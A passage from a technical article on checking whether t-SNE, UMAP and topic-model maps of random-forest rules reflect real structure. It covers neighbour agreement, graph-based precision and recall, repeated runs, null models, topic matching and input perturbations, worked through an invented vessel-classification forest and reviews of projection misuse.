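Here $N_k(i)$ contains the $k$ nearest rules to $i$, $c_i$ is the class that rule $i$ predicts, and $I$ is 1 if the classes match and 0 otherwise. In the invented forest, all 24 neighbours in the table predict the same class as their rule, but only 20 of the 24 on the map do, so the projection produced the mixing among slow rules. With five anchoring and seven trawling rules, random neighbours would agree 47% of the time. In a real forest, the analyst should repeat the count without sibling rules.

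Neighbour agreement does not show whether a class forms one cluster or many small ones. Van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, proposed two measures that separate these questions. They treat the affinities that t-SNE computes before placing any dots as a graph, in which a line joins two items with substantial affinity. Precision is the share of an item's total affinity that goes to items with the same label:

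$$P(i) = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{TP}_i} w_{ij}}{\sum_{j \in \Gamma(i)} w_{ij}}$$

where $\Gamma(i)$ contains the neighbours of item $i$, $\text{TP}_i$ those with its label, and $w_{ij}$ is the affinity. Recall measures whether items with the same label are connected:

$$R_\alpha(i) = \frac{|\text{TP}_i|}{|\text{TP}_i| + \alpha|\text{FN}_i| + (1-\alpha)|\overline{\text{FN}}_i|}$$

$\text{FN}_i$ contains the items that share $i$'s label but have no direct line to it. $\overline{\text{FN}}_i$ contains those that $i$ cannot reach even through other items with that label. Recall is 1 at $\alpha = 0$ if a chain of neighbours joins the whole group, but at $\alpha = 1$ every pair must be neighbours.

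For a simple version of this graph, join two of the invented rules if either is among the other's two nearest in the table, and give every line the same weight:

| Label | Precision | Recall ($\alpha = 0$) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts anchoring | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Predicts trawling | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Member of the mixed group on the map | 0.50 | 0.33 |

In the table, each class forms a connected group, but the mixed group does not. A1 neighbours A2 and A5, and T1 neighbours T2 and T5, but no line connects the two pairs.

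Van der Hoorn and colleagues used the same reasoning on real data. In one UMAP map, a class appeared in two pieces with another class between them, although the class's recall showed that the graph connected its members. A second run with the same settings kept the class together. They also examined 735 recordings of human activity with six labels, where precision suggested about three groups because several activities shared most of their neighbours. The labels did not match the clusters, and no improvement to the map could have separated all six.

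Low precision for the predicted classes is a finding about the rules, not necessarily a fault. The measures, like the map, depend on affinities, so they cannot show how strong a cluster is.

### Changing the seed, the start and the perplexity

The next check is whether the pattern depends on the run. *LambdaLens* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a cluster may split after a change of settings either because the optimiser arranged the same neighbourhoods differently or because the neighbourhoods themselves changed. Changing the perplexity alters the neighbourhoods, while a new starting position can alter only their arrangement.

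They recommend changing one setting at a time and keeping everything else fixed, including the seed and starting positions. To compare two maps, they shift, rotate and reflect one to fit the other as closely as possible, then measure how much the dots' positions still differ. With random starts, maps made with different seeds differed by about 17% to 27% of the map's overall size. An analyst who changed the seed and the perplexity together could easily mistake this variation for an effect of perplexity.

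Running t-SNE at several perplexities is worthwhile because one value may not suit every group. Van der Hoorn and colleagues examined 19,029 nerve fibres in eight classes. At the default perplexity of 30, t-SNE broke the classes into many small clusters. The best overall value was 606, but one class became fully connected only at 1,331. At 4,609, that class was denser, but several others had moved much closer together.

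A pattern that appears in every run may still be false. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) compared repeated UMAP maps of 31 data sets, with up to 1,000 runs for each. Some maps changed a lot between runs, such as those of circles in three dimensions, where the number of visible clusters varied. Maps of points from a single three-dimensional bell-shaped distribution were extremely stable, but they showed denser and emptier areas that were only noise. The median of 1,000 of these maps looked almost the same as one map.

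The researchers suggest adding a little random noise to the data before each run. Noise of 1% or 5% reduced the false detail without much effect on average quality, while more noise made the maps less accurate locally. For a rule map, the analyst could shift each threshold by about 1% of its feature's range and see whether the cluster remains. The study tested only UMAP with default settings, so t-SNE may behave differently.

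In the invented forest example, the mixed group might appear in all 20 runs, but it would still conflict with the table of distances. Agreement between runs therefore cannot replace the earlier comparison with that table.

### What appears when there is nothing to find

A pattern can match the distances and persist after small changes, but still reflect how trees grow instead of what the forest learned. To check for this with a null model, the analyst removes the structure of interest, repeats the whole analysis many times and counts how often an equally strong pattern appears.

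The simplest null model for a topic shuffles conditions among rules. Ten of the invented rules have a condition on port distance, five requiring a short distance and five a long one. Four of the ten also require low speed. Suppose a topic model groups low speed with a short distance from port, a combination that occurs in two rules, A1 and A2. If the analyst redistributes the ten port conditions at random, the four slow rules receive an average of 4 × 5/10 = 2 short-distance conditions. The chance that they receive at least two is

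$$1 - \frac{\binom{5}{4} + 5\binom{5}{3}}{\binom{10}{4}} = 1 - \frac{55}{210} \approx 0.74$$

Trees 1 and 2 both split their slow vessels by port distance, so low speed occurs with a long distance, in T1 and T2, just as often as with a short one. The combination of low speed and short distance is therefore no more common than chance would predict.

In a large forest, comparison with shuffled rules is often too weak a test. Some conditions occur together only because one is near the root of a tree and the other is below it, and shuffling separates them. A real forest may therefore contain more frequent combinations than the shuffled rules even if it has learned nothing.

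Retraining on shuffled labels is a stricter test. The analyst randomly reassigns the training labels, trains a new forest with the same settings, and repeats the map or topic model. The new trees still grow from a root and use the same correlated features, but they have nothing general to learn about the classes. A proximity plot may still separate the classes, as the earlier derivation for random labels showed.

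Trees grown to purity on shuffled labels usually need many more leaves than trees grown on the real labels, which would make the two forests' rules hard to compare. Limiting both forests to the same number of leaves per tree solves this. Clusters of rules that restrict the same feature will probably appear with shuffled labels too, since any forest that often splits on port distance will contain many rules about port distance. If they do, those clusters are weak evidence of how the classifier separates its classes.

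Neighbour agreement might give a different result. Suppose all neighbours predict the same class in 3 of 99 shuffled forests. The p-value is then (3 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.04, so the agreement in the invented forest would be unlikely to arise from tree growth alone. The analyst must choose the measure in advance. Testing only the most striking of many clusters would make the p-value too low, unless the analyst also searched each shuffled forest for its most striking cluster.

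### Matching topics between runs

Topics have no fixed order, so topic 1 in one run may correspond to topic 4 in the next. The analyst first needs a measure of similarity. A common choice is the cosine similarity of their term weights:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_t a_t b_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t a_t^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t b_t^2}}$$

The similarity between two topics is 1 if they have the same terms in the same proportions and 0 if they share no terms. Multiplying all the weights in a topic by a constant does not change it, which avoids the problem of scale in NMF. The analyst then pairs the topics one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible.

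The six rules from trees 1 and 2 show why each topic should have only one partner. If we ignore the exact thresholds, their conditions are "slow", "fast", "near port" and "far from port". Two different pairs of topics fit these rules equally well, each with a total squared error of 2. The table gives the similarities between them:

| | Second run: slow (weight 2), near port (1), far from port (1) | Second run: fast |
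|---|---|---|
| First run: slow, near port | 0.87 | 0 |
| First run: slow, far from port | 0.87 | 0 |

If we match each of the two topics from the first run to its closest topic in the second, both match the same one and the average similarity is 0.87. If each topic can be matched only once, the average is (0.87 + 0)/2 ≈ 0.43. The second figure better reflects the change between runs, because a topic for fast vessels replaced the distinction between near and far.

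An analyst should report this similarity for each topic, averaged over many runs, because some topics in a model may be stable while others change with every run. Fitting the model separately to each half of the trees, as described earlier, is a harder test than changing the seed. Even if a topic passes that test, it may reflect only the encoding or the way trees grow.

### Changing inputs and rules

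None of these checks shows whether a cluster affects the forest's decisions. Testing that requires inputs the forest was not trained on. Suppose the analyst has 200 such segments, in which slow vessels have a speed of 0.1 and fast ones 0.5. To test the original claim, the analyst sets every vessel's speed to 0.5. In a second test, the analyst keeps the original speeds and sets every vessel's port distance to 0.6.

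| Vessels | Number | Votes for anchoring | After raising speed | After moving out to sea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, port distance 0.05 | 80 | 5 of 5: anchored | 3 of 5: anchored | 0 of 5: trawling |
| Slow, port distance 0.20 | 20 | 3 of 5: anchored | 1 of 5: trawling | 0 of 5: trawling |
| Slow, port distance 0.60 | 60 | 0 of 5: trawling | 0 of 5: trawling | 0 of 5: trawling |
| Fast, port distance 0.60 | 40 | 0 of 5: trawling | 0 of 5: trawling | 0 of 5: trawling |

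The forest classifies 100 vessels as anchored. Raising their speed changes 20 of these predictions, while changing their location changes all 100. The claim about low speed therefore does not hold in general. Low speed matters for vessels at a moderate distance from port, but very close to port the forest predicts anchoring at any speed.

A1 and A2 each apply to 100 segments, half the data, but their votes are decisive only on the 20 where the result is three to two. On the other 80 the vote is five to nothing, so neither vote affects the result. Coverage alone would therefore overstate their importance. Counting decisive votes requires no retraining and shows which rules the forest currently depends on. However, it misses rules that matter only together. For example, no single vote is decisive in a four-to-one result, but changing two of the majority votes would reverse it.

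Deleting a group of rules tests their combined effect. Without A1 and A2, trees 1 and 2 cast no vote on vessels that are slow and near port, and the prediction changes for the same 20 vessels. Deleting A3 and A4 instead, which also predict anchoring and cover 80 segments each, changes no predictions. This comparison is useful because deleting any large group of rules may have some effect. In a real forest, the comparison groups should be random sets of rules with similar coverage and the same predicted class.

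If the held-out segments have labels, the analyst can also measure accuracy. But the number of changed predictions is more informative about the classifier's logic, because accuracy can stay the same when a change corrects one error and causes another.

Studies of rule-based models use related checks. *Federated Rule Ensemble Method in Medical Data* (2026) started with 82 rules and chose the five most important among those that applied to more than 10% of patients. It then compared death rates between patients who met each rule and those who did not, and found clear differences. This shows that the rules identify groups with different risks, but not how much the model's predictions depend on any one rule, because several rules could identify nearly the same patients.

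*Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) reports a case study in which performance on validation data stopped improving after about ten rules. If a small set of rules predicts as well as a large one, most of the remaining rules add little to the predictions, however much space they occupy on a map. But the small set may reach its predictions differently from the original forest, so its rules are not necessarily the ones the forest relied on.

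The tests with changed inputs also have a limit. None of the 200 vessels is both fast and close to port, so raising the speed of the first group creates inputs unlike any in the data. The result correctly describes how the forest would classify those inputs, but may be of little use for explaining how it classifies the vessels it normally receives.

### Costs, and what is possible without data

The costs differ greatly. For a forest the size of the vessel model, with 9,939 rules and 100 trees, the main requirements are:

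| Check | Data needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Map against distances, neighbour agreement | none | about 49 million distances between rules |
| Precision and recall | none | one neighbour graph for each perplexity |
| Repeated maps | none | one new map for each run |
| Shuffled conditions | none | one new map or topic model for each shuffle |
| Shuffled labels | training data with labels | 9,900 new trees for 99 shuffles |
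| Topic matching | none | one new topic model for each run |
| Changed inputs or deleted rules | held-out inputs; labels only for accuracy | new predictions for each change |

An auditor who has the rules but no data can run most of these checks. The auditor can even compute the forest's predictions for made-up inputs, as long as the list of rules keeps duplicates and records which tree each rule came from. But the result then depends on which inputs the auditor chooses.

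Suppose an auditor of the invented forest considers slow vessels spread evenly over all distances from port. The forest classifies them as anchored up to a distance of 0.26. If their speed increases, it does so only up to 0.08. The change affects (0.26 − 0.08)/0.26 = 69% of the vessels that the forest had classified as anchored, compared with 20% in the held-out data. Both figures are correct, but they differ because most of the anchored vessels in the data are very close to port. Without data, the auditor can identify the distances at which speed changes the classification but can't estimate how often this happens.

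### Why analysts skip the checks

Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, reviewed 136 papers that used projections in visual analytics. They counted a projection as misused if the task depended on structure it was not designed to preserve, such as comparing distances between clusters on a t-SNE map. t-SNE was the most used method, appearing in 75 papers, and also the most often misused. About 44% of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method. Misuse remained common after widely read guides to t-SNE and UMAP appeared in 2016 and 2019.

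The count depends on which tasks the researchers considered suitable for each method. For example, they considered t-SNE suitable for finding outliers, although Bergam and colleagues found that it mixed 50 frauds with normal cases. The researchers also judged each paper mainly by its choice of method, so they could count a paper as misuse even if its authors had checked the distances separately.

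For the choice of method, Jeon and colleagues relied partly on *Revisiting Dimensionality Reduction Techniques for Visual Cluster Analysis*, a 2021 user study by Xia, Zhang and colleagues. People found clusters most successfully on t-SNE and UMAP maps, but compared densities better on linear projections. Xia and colleagues chose data sets whose clusters were clearly visible in at least one projection, so their study doesn't show how often people see clusters where there are none.

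Interviews with 12 researchers who use projections suggest why they skip checks. Eight had adjusted the settings by hand to get a map that was easy to interpret or looked good, with well-separated groups. Four did not understand what the settings did. Three chose UMAP because they feared that reviewers would criticise a less familiar method. Others followed advice from colleagues or a chatbot, and one said, "My advisor recommended UMAP, and I used it without verification". The group was small and came partly from one university, so these numbers can't be used to estimate how common the habits are.

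Jeon and colleagues also interviewed eight experts on projection methods. Five blamed polished software that makes t-SNE and UMAP much easier to use than the alternatives. Two suspected that people naturally prefer maps with clear clusters. If so, adjusting settings until a map looks good will tend to produce clusters whether or not the data contain them.

*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* reviewed 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business and found similar habits. Researchers most often used a projection to confirm something they already expected, treating visible separation as an informal statistical test. Papers often omitted settings such as perplexity. Some also ran statistical tests on the projected positions, although the projection had already used the same data to find directions in which the data differed.

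In one of the chemistry papers, PCA did not clearly separate three species of turmeric, and the researchers left out the plot. They then separated the species with a supervised method, which uses the species labels. The species may well differ chemically, but a supervised method can separate groups more clearly than the measurements justify. Testing the method on new samples would show whether the difference was real.

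To reduce misuse, Jeon and colleagues recommend choosing the task first, then a suitable method and quality measure, then the settings that score best on that measure, and finally marking the distorted parts of the map. Fixing the measure in advance makes it harder to select a map for its appearance. But these steps only test whether the map represents its data faithfully. A rule map is built from the rules' conditions, so an analyst who follows all four steps still has to test the forest's predictions.
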